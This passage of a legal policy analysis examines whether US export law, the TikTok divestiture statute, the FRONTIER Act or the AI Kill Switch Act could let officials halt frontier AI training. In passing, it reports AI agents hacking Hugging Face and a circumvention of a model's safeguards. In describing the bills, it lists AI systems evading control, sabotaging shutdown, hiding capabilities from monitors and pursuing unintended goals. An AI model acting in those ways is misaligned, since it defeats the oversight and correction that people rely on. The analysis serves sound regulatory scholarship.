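Another objection relies on section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. *Harvard Law Review* calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, because the exemption covers software already in wide circulation. This objection is weaker than the one about remote access. Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for three days, but nobody outside the company had received a copy. To raise both objections, the company would have had to argue that customers never obtain the model and also that it had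 published the model. Lawyers may plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but a judge would probably find the remote-access argument more convincing.

The text of section 4817 raises two further problems. Interim controls apply to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)," and the identification process must include a period for public notice and comment. The statute appears to require identification first, although the government could argue that an interim control is useful because it can come before the process ends. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was necessary.

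The statutory subsection that Lutnick cited also forbids the Secretary to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), a part of IEEPA that protects "informational materials." *Harvard Law Review* treats that protection as missing from the export regulations, but a challenger could invoke the statute directly if a court agreed that a model or its answers are informational materials.

No court ruled on the order. Anthropic obeyed it while negotiating. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. The dispute therefore left no precedent, and a future administration could try the same theory.

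### What export law lacks as a basis for a halt

The Export Control Reform Act would be a poor basis for a training halt even if a court had upheld every part of the June order. Section 4817(b)(1) covers the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of technology and does not mention training. A company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. BIS could probably require a license before foreign employees handle the weights, since even critics of the order treat weights as technology. Losing those researchers might slow a training run badly, but the company could lawfully continue it.

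The Act's provisions on weapons of mass destruction come closest to covering domestic work. According to Just Security, Commerce may privately tell an American company that it needs a license for any activity that may involve developing such weapons. A government lawyer could argue that training a model able to design a biological weapon is such an activity. After the tariff ruling, a court would want better evidence that Congress meant the Act to cover such training.

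The Act also let Lutnick impose the order without publishing a finding. The public learned of the order from Anthropic and first saw its wording when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Section 4817 requires a report to congressional committees at least every 180 days, but an 18-day order can begin and end between reports.

Nothing required the order to end, either. It ran "until further notice," and the June 26 letter let Lutnick tighten the restrictions again if circumstances changed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the statute behind the order, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date.

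The most serious gap is in court review. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets people harmed by an agency's action sue and lets judges set aside action that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned basis (5 U.S.C. 701–706). Section 4821(a) of title 50 exempts export control functions from these judicial review provisions, with two exceptions, one of them in the section on penalties. It also exempts those functions from the general rules on notice, comment and hearings.

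A developer therefore could not bring the usual claim that the Secretary had weighed the evidence badly, for example by misjudging a jailbreak. It could still argue that he had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The exemption also leaves section 4817's notice requirement in place, because that requirement does not come from the Administrative Procedure Act.

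### Calls for a statutory process

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and that the order did not meet that standard. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days earlier, calling for third-party assessment of models and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Both statements concern the release of models, so they do not show that the company would accept a government power to stop training.

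The order raised concerns about favoritism. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. A statute with a fixed trigger would not keep officials from being biased against a company, but it would let a court check their decisions against the trigger.

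On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked for every legal authority behind the order and the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria and timeline would govern lifting the order. The members did not call for a new statute, but their questions are a useful checklist for drafting one, because a good halt provision would resolve most of them before an official signed an order.

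The dispute continued at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026) covered. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to all. Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that officials had the authority to make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. He expected more rules on frontier releases. But when the Republican Keith Self asked about scrutinizing the agency's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." Jay Obernolte, one of the two Republicans who had signed the June letter, put forward the FRONTIER Act, also in July.

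## The TikTok law, a shutdown statute that was upheld

Lutnick withdrew the order against Anthropic before any judge could rule on it, but courts have ruled on two attempts to ban TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, one by emergency order and one by statute. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA, the law at issue in the tariff case, to prohibit certain transactions with ByteDance. Two federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded his authority under IEEPA. In April 2024 Congress passed a law against the same app, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

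The government's central fear, that China could use the app to collect Americans' data, was much the same in 2020 and 2025. By 2025 the government had four more years of evidence, so the comparison is imperfect, but the 2020 prohibitions failed because the executive branch lacked the authority to impose them.

The House committee behind the bill wrote in *House Report 118-417* that "current law does not address" a foreign adversary's control of a company that runs an app. A sentence like that helps explain why a new statute is necessary. But if the bill died, a developer could quote the sentence against a president who then claimed the same power under an older law.

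### Two routes and their clocks

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on April 24, 2024. Its text, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, bars app stores from offering a covered app in the United States and internet hosting companies from supporting it there. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who gets access through the violation, which for TikTok's 170 million users could in theory total $850 billion. A halt statute could copy this design by forbidding cloud companies to supply computing power for a prohibited training run, though that would not stop a developer with its own data centers.

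Congress named TikTok, ByteDance and ByteDance's subsidiaries in the ban, so no official had to find that the app was dangerous. The ban took effect 270 days after enactment, on January 19, 2025.

The President can extend the ban to another company if it runs an app on which users post content for one another, has more than a million monthly users, and is controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A 20% stake held by owners based in one of those countries counts as control. The President must first publish a notice proposing to designate the company and, at least 30 days before the designation, send Congress a public report describing the specific security concern and the assets the company would need to sell. The ban starts 270 days after the designation.

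Under either route, a company can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture," a sale that the President determines would end foreign control. A sale after the deadline lifts the ban. The President may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that the parties have identified a path to a sale, made significant progress and signed binding agreements.

Challengers may sue only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. They had 165 days from enactment to challenge the law itself, and they have 90 days to challenge any later action or finding under it. The 165-day limit left the courts at least 105 days to rule before the ban began, and the Supreme Court ruled two days before it did.

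Congress also wrote the law so that if a court struck down the provisions naming TikTok, the President could still designate the app. A halt statute that imposes a pause directly could include a similar backup power.

The courts upheld only the part of the Act that names TikTok. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit declined to consider the President's power to designate other companies, because no president had used it. Of the Act's provisions, that power most resembles an official's order to halt training. The case is therefore better support for a pause that Congress writes into a statute than for one that Congress authorizes a Secretary to order.

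### Why the law survived

TikTok mainly argued that the law violated the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech for its content, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, which must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Whether training a model is protected speech is a separate question.

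The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. It found the law content neutral because the law dealt with who controlled the app, and TikTok could not have avoided the ban by showing different videos. The justices also found that TikTok's size, the data it collected and China's ability to demand that data from ByteDance justified singling it out. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the law even on the assumption that strict scrutiny applied.

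TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, since it had better ways to spy. The Supreme Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" and that legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. Congress needed only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used the app in this way. A government defending a training halt could cite this passage, because it would also be acting against a harm that had not happened. The Court took the rule from a case about cable television, so it does not depend on a foreign enemy. But the justices also gave the government's judgment extra respect because the case involved national security and foreign policy.

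The long record also helped the government. The D.C. Circuit called its conclusion "fact-bound" and gave heavy weight to the years that Congress and two presidents had spent on the problem. In 2021 and 2022, TikTok and the executive branch held at least 14 meetings or calls about a possible security agreement. TikTok's final offer included a "kill switch" that would have let the government shut the app down in certain circumstances. Officials thought those circumstances were too limited and doubted they could monitor the company. When TikTok argued in court that the agreement would have been a milder solution, the government could show that it had considered the offer in detail and explain why it had rejected it.

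TikTok also argued that Congress had to make formal findings before acting against a single company. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Congress does not have to build the kind of record that courts expect from an agency. A statute pausing AI training could therefore survive without formal findings, although hearings and a committee report would help defend it.

Both courts set aside the government's classified filings and relied only on public evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, because TikTok's lawyers could not answer evidence they had not seen. He doubted that the law was content neutral but voted to uphold it, partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives. A Secretary who has to stop a training run within days will not have time to do that, so Congress would do well to examine the milder options when it writes the statute.

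### Naming a company in a statute

TikTok also claimed that the law was a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, which Article I of the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court asked the parties to focus on the First Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* notes, so only the D.C. Circuit ruled on this claim. That ruling would carry particular weight if Congress sent challenges to a halt statute to the same court.

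A law is a bill of attainder if it singles out its target and imposes punishment. The Act plainly singled out TikTok, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the ban was punishment. The government argued that the Bill of Attainder Clause does not protect corporations. The judges left that question open and applied three tests for punishment.

Under the historical test, courts compare a law with the punishments that legislatures once imposed, such as confiscating property or barring people from a profession. TikTok said the Act did both. The court answered that a forced sale is not a confiscation and that the ban was closer to an ordinary restriction on a line of business. TikTok could also return to the American market whenever it completed a sale.

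Under the functional test, a law fails if its burden is so disproportionate that the law's stated purpose is not believable. The court thought Congress was trying to remove a future risk, which is a conventional response to a security threat. The motivational test requires "unmistakable evidence" that Congress meant to punish, and a few hostile remarks by legislators are not enough.

Suppose Congress responds to a serious accident by naming one AI developer and permanently barring it from training large models. Its competitors keep training similar models, and the bill's sponsors say the company must be punished for what it did. The developer would have a much better case than TikTok had, because it could never regain the right to train and the exemption for its competitors would make the safety purpose hard to believe. Congress could avoid most of this legal risk by covering every developer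 above a stated threshold and letting each one resume training when it meets a stated safety condition. An official's order under a general statute would carry even less risk, because the Bill of Attainder Clause applies mainly to punishment by the legislature.

TikTok's equal protection claim failed for similar reasons. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress may treat one company differently if doing so serves an appropriate government interest. It contrasted the TikTok law with an earlier media ownership law that targeted a single person and had little connection to its supposed purpose.

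### Five extensions and a sale

The ban took effect on time, but neither President Biden nor President Trump enforced it. Biden, whose term ended the day after the deadline, had already said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). TikTok went offline in the United States after the ruling and came back almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025).

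Then, every few months, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to penalize the companies that kept the app running. A lawsuit described in Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026) lists five extensions, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. The Act allows only one extension, of no more than 90 days.

The Act makes enforcement mandatory, so weak wording does not explain the lack of enforcement. The Attorney General "shall" investigate potential violations and "shall pursue enforcement" if an investigation finds one. But the duty to enforce never arises if the Attorney General never completes an investigation.

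The dispute over ownership ended in January 2026, when TikTok formed a new American company to run the app in the United States. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together took a 45% stake, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% threshold for control.

The deal probably does not satisfy the law. The Act requires a sale to rule out any cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos. In a March lawsuit in the D.C. Circuit, two shareholders of TikTok's competitors allege that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the new company (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). But Congress let the President decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump approved this one.

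In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the shareholders had sued too late and had no standing (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*). The timing argument presumably rests on the Act's 90-day limit. A short deadline makes sense for a company challenging a ban, but it also helps an administration that ignores the ban. The standing argument points to a similar imbalance, since a company under a ban can easily show an injury, while the people the ban is meant to protect may struggle to.

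A halt statute could also go unenforced, however well it was drafted. A president with clear authority to stop a training run could still choose not to use it. Writing the pause into the law would not solve the problem, since the TikTok ban took effect automatically and still depended on the Attorney General to enforce it. Congress could give someone outside the administration a right to sue, though that person would still need an injury that a court recognizes.

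An unenforced ban may still have some effect. The D.C. Circuit predicted that the risk of penalties alone could lead companies to drop TikTok, and a cautious developer might likewise pause training for fear that a later administration would enforce the law.

### Foreign control and dangerous technology

Congress acted against TikTok because of who controlled it. The Supreme Court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A halt statute would usually apply to American companies, and Congress would justify it by arguing that the technology is dangerous whoever owns it. The TikTok ruling would be a closer precedent for a law against a Chinese developer training models in the United States, but such a law would not cover most of the companies that train the largest models.

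The government could also point to a U.S. tradition of restricting foreign ownership of broadcasters, which is more than a century old according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The D.C. Circuit treated the TikTok law as part of that tradition. There is no similar tradition of stopping companies from training AI models.

TikTok could also have avoided the ban through a real sale, which would have ended the danger that Congress had identified and let the new owner keep showing the same videos. The Supreme Court relied on this when it called the law a "conditional ban." Selling a dangerous AI model would not make it safe, so a halt statute needs a different condition for resuming, such as passing a specified test or fixing a specified flaw. Experts may disagree about whether any available test is good enough.

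The TikTok law's schedule would not work in an emergency either. Under the President's route, a ban starts at least 300 days after the report to Congress. A developer that received notice on the first day could finish a large training run before the ban began.

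## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

About three weeks after Howard Lutnick withdrew his order against Anthropic's models, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Commerce Secretary an express emergency power over AI. Most of the bill's 74 pages deal with disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, if the Secretary finds that this activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk."

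The clause is a good start after the tariff ruling. It names the official, the kind of model and the act of suspending, so the government would not have to argue that a word like "regulate" includes the power to order a halt. But it does not mention training, and some of the bill's definitions fit a finished model better than one still in training.

### The danger that justifies an order

Under section 2, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

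- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight or intervention, either to carry out a cyberattack or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Secretary may not count lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. The Secretary also may not count information that people can get in similar form from sources other than AI models. In June, Anthropic defended Fable partly by pointing out that competitors' models could find the same software flaws. That defense would not qualify Fable for this exclusion, though Anthropic could still argue that help from any public model is "publicly available"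 under the weapons clause.

The definition closely follows one in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, which uses its version to determine what developers must plan for and report. In section 8, the definition would determine whether the government can stop a company's work, so lawyers would contest its wording much harder. For example, a model that ran a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each without human oversight would take $2 billion in all, but it would not meet the definition unless a court treated the frauds as a single incident.

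The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, a risk that exists today is "present" even if the disaster is ten years away, so almost every catastrophic risk would qualify. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" pointless. It could add that the bill distinguishes imminent catastrophic risks from other catastrophic risks, since an auditor who withdraws a favorable report must separately assess whether the problem poses an imminent one. Judges now decide such questions for themselves, and they would probably require the disaster to be fairly close in time. A drafter could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the disaster must be likely to happen.

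The Secretary can issue an emergency order before any accident happens, but needs evidence that the developer's continued work could foreseeably contribute to an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An accident alone would not be enough. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another tech company, Hugging Face, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts. If no human meaningfully oversaw the agents, the hack was a kind of conduct the Act lists, but the Secretary would still need evidence of that larger risk.

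### The finding

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them to the developer's work, and attach it. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing them.

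The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but may overrule that official's advice. The bill requires the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary does not need a referral to act and may decline to act on one.

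Section 8 does not require the Secretary to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as auditors do elsewhere in the bill, or to choose the mildest restriction that would work. The government therefore has less to prove, but a developer can complain that the Secretary shut down valuable research when a smaller step would have been enough.

The Secretary may limit an order to part of the developer's work, or to certain people, purposes or means of access, and may make it depend on safeguards. For example, the Secretary could forbid a training run on computers connected to the internet but let it continue on isolated ones.

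### What an order contains and whom it binds

Every emergency order must identify the developer and the model or models, and describe "with reasonable particularity" the conduct that creates the danger. It must also state the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. If the developer could fix the danger, the Secretary must describe how, but the Secretary may issue an order even when no fix is known.

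Lutnick's June letter would have failed most of these requirements. Obernolte and other House members had to ask him what the criteria were for lifting it. Under Obernolte's bill, the order itself would tell the developer those criteria.

An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them in the forbidden work. A cloud company that knowingly supplied computing power for a suspended training run could therefore violate the order.

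Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers any version of the model produced by altering its weights, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without these rules, a developer could resume training on a renamed copy or use the suspended model to train a new one.

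The rule on derived models is broader than the list of people who must obey an order. Suppose an unrelated company collected millions of answers from the developer's model while it was on sale, and trains its own model on them after the order. The new model falls within the order's terms, but the company is not an affiliate or successor of the developer and is not acting together with it. A court would probably hold that the company is free to continue, because the bill states separately whom an order binds. The Secretary would then have to issue a second order against that company, and could do so only if its model was large enough to qualify.

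### The timeline

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the developer's work presents an imminent catastrophic risk, not a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and to fix the problem, but the Secretary may skip that step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close. Since every order under section 8 rests on an imminent risk, a Secretary who wanted to act quickly could make that claim in most cases. The Secretary must then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after serving the order.

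The developer has 10 days from service of the order to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, and may choose the hearing officer. At the hearing, the developer sees all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase. For most claims, this hearing is the developer's only forum at this stage, because courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows.

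A provisional order ends after 45 days or, if the developer applied for a hearing in time, 7 days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with the full written finding before the provisional order ends. The final order lasts 90 days.

The table counts from the day of service and assumes that the Secretary uses all the time available.

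| Developer's move | Hearing decision due | Provisional order ends by | Final order ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests no hearing | None | Day 45 | Day 135 |
| Applies on day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 135 |
| Applies on day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | Day 128 |

The first two stages can therefore last 135 days. A developer can shorten that maximum by applying in the first week, as the last row shows. If it applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, 5 days remain to issue the final order. A careful Secretary would issue it before day 45, since the provisional order lapses "upon" that day and must still be in effect when the final order comes out.

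If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue a final order without one in effect. The Secretary also could not issue a new provisional order against the same work unless the facts had materially changed. A hearing that ran past day 45 would therefore free the developer to resume training even if the danger was as great as before. The limit on new orders stops the Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another without ever making the full finding. A drafter could keep that protection and still allow a short extension when the developer has caused the delay.

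The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that date. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, and three would bring the total to 405 days.

### Ending and enforcing an order

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the stated criteria, or once the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After one refusal, the Secretary may summarily reject further applications that do not rely substantially on new facts.

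The House and Senate commerce committees and both judiciary committees receive a copy of each order within 3 days, along with the reasons for it and any technical assessment. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but need not publish provisional orders. The public might therefore not learn of a 45-day training halt unless the developer or someone in Congress disclosed it, much as the public learned of Lutnick's order from Anthropic.

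A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that kept training through all 135 days would face up to $1.35 billion. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison probably deters a rich company's executives more than the financial penalties do. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court in Washington for an injunction. The judge must grant it if the Attorney General proves an actual or threatened violation, without the usual requirement to show irreparable harm.

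These penalties depend on the Attorney General, who "may" sue but does not have to. The TikTok law used "shall," and the ban still went unenforced. Section 8 also gives the Secretary no power to inspect a data center and confirm that training has stopped. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary might be able to order a special audit under another section of the bill. The government would have to either trust smaller developers to comply or sue them.

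### The exclusivity clause

Subsection (l) would make section 8 the "exclusive means" of halting frontier AI work on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause applies to "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President." It covers any action that has "the purpose or effect of suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the official's reason. No other law could authorize such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8. An action outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

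Courts hesitate to read a general restriction on "agencies" as covering the President, so naming him keeps the government from arguing that he is exempt. Trump claimed in September that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. If this clause became law, he could not use an older statute to halt a training run over imminent catastrophic risk, and trying to do so would look much more like Youngstown category three.

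Officials could evade the clause because it depends on their reason for acting. Lutnick's stated reason in June was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A Secretary who gave that reason again could argue that the clause did not apply. The developer would reply that fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial part of the motive, and a judge would have to decide which account to believe. Oddly, the clause would also limit officials to section 8 for the gravest dangers, while leaving them whatever powers older laws give them over smaller ones, such as a risk of $500 million in damage, which falls below the bill's definition.

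Informal pressure would also be hard to stop. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A request like that might count as an action with the "purpose" of restricting deployment. But declaring it unenforceable would change little, since a company has no legal duty to comply with a request anyway.

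### Does "development" include training?

Section 2 defines "deploy" in detail but does not define "development" or "internal use." In ordinary speech, developing an AI model consists largely of training it, and most judges would probably start there. The developer's best counterargument is that other parts of the bill list training separately from development, which would be unnecessary if development already included it. The definition of AI-related spending covers "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation," and the section on state laws refers several times to "development, training, evaluation, or release." Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly about tariffs when he pointed out that Congress names duties in the laws that allow them.

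The government has a better argument here than it had in the tariff case. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. If training a model makes a company a developer, it is hard to argue that training is not development. The rule on derived models also applies to any model "developed" after the order and "trained" on the suspended one, which makes little sense unless an order can stop training. This wording could well satisfy Justices Barrett and Kagan, while Justice Gorsuch's vote would be the least certain.

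The government would probably win this argument, but Congress should make it unnecessary by writing "development (including training)" into the bill. Congress could also explain the point in a committee report, which would help with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who considers legislative history. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill would not help, because it repeats the phrase "development, deployment, or internal use" without explaining it.

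A second difficulty is that the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with computing power above the threshold. Halfway through a first training run, a model may not have reached that amount, so the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet and that the Secretary has nothing to suspend. The government would reply that a power to stop training must apply before the training is finished, and that the bill's reference to companies that have "initiated" training assumes a frontier model can be unfinished. That reply is sensible, but the order would still be safest against further training of a model that has already passed the threshold, and weakest against a new run in its first weeks. Adding "or that a developer is training, or plans to train," to the definition would cover both cases.

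The same part of the bill contains a clerical error. The definition of "frontier developer" refers to the computing power described in "subsection (l)," but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. "Frontier model" is the twelfth definition and "l" is the twelfth letter, so the drafters evidently switched from letters to numbers without updating the reference. A court would very likely correct the error, but a developer whose staff faced prison terms would have a strong reason to raise it.

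The Secretary must also find that the development itself presents the danger. If a model would be dangerous only if the public could use it, the developer could argue that the Secretary may block its release but not its training. To halt training, the Secretary would need evidence of a danger that arises before release, for example that the model might break out of its test environment, or that thieves might copy its weights and use them to build a weapon.

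### One developer at a time

Each order names "the frontier developer subject to the order" and is based on a finding about that developer's work with a particular model. Section 8 does not authorize the Secretary to halt training across the industry.

If researchers discovered that a training method used by six companies makes models likely to escape control, the Secretary would have to issue six provisional orders and, within 45 days, make six findings. Under federal law, singular words generally include the plural, so the government might put all six companies in one document. Each company could still insist on its own hearing and on evidence about its own model. A seventh company that adopted the method later could train until the Secretary acted against it.

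Future models pose a similar problem even within one company. A developer under an order could train a new model from scratch, using new data and nothing from the suspended model. The rule on derived models would not apply, so the Secretary would need new evidence and a new order. If training had not yet begun, the developer could also argue that the Secretary cannot suspend work that has not started, although the power to "restrict" development might cover future work.

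These limits make an individual order easier to defend against a major questions challenge. If Congress wanted an industry-wide pause, it would have to write a separate clause for it.

### Supporters, critics and the rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the drafters split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In July, Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations, according to Broadband Breakfast. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference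 in September, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

After the Hugging Face attack, another Democrat, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models to strengthen the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Critics have concentrated on state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, and civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups objected. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. At a panel on December 1, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate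 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, who wants one national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. None of these arguments is against emergency orders, but the dispute over state law could decide whether section 8 takes effect.

Trahan's rewrite tries to settle that dispute by letting stricter state laws stand. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not affect section 8, though the full text may include changes that do.

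The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is now in line to take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Outside groups are already sending the new majority their proposals. One, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Adding the word "training" to section 8 would go further than that proposal.

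## The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after something has gone wrong. The draft on Lieu's website, dated July 13, does not mention training. If Congress passed this bill and no other, a developer could argue that Congress left training out deliberately.

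The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to:

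- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose certain risks
- shut the system down

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

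### Acting after an incident

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
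- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second event requires any harm, although Lieu's office says the power covers systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under a literal reading, a loss of control would include a shopping assistant ignoring its instructions in order to collect better reviews. The Secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would probably reject a full shutdown in that case.

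An incident makes a good trigger in court because a judge can check whether it happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that a catastrophe is impending, which is harder to prove. But requiring an incident would prevent the Secretary of Homeland Security from acting on a warning. If a developer's own tests showed that a new model could help design a dangerous virus, no listed incident would have happened yet.

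Before the June dispute over Anthropic's models, researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but nobody had reported an incident of the kind the bill lists. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that dispute.

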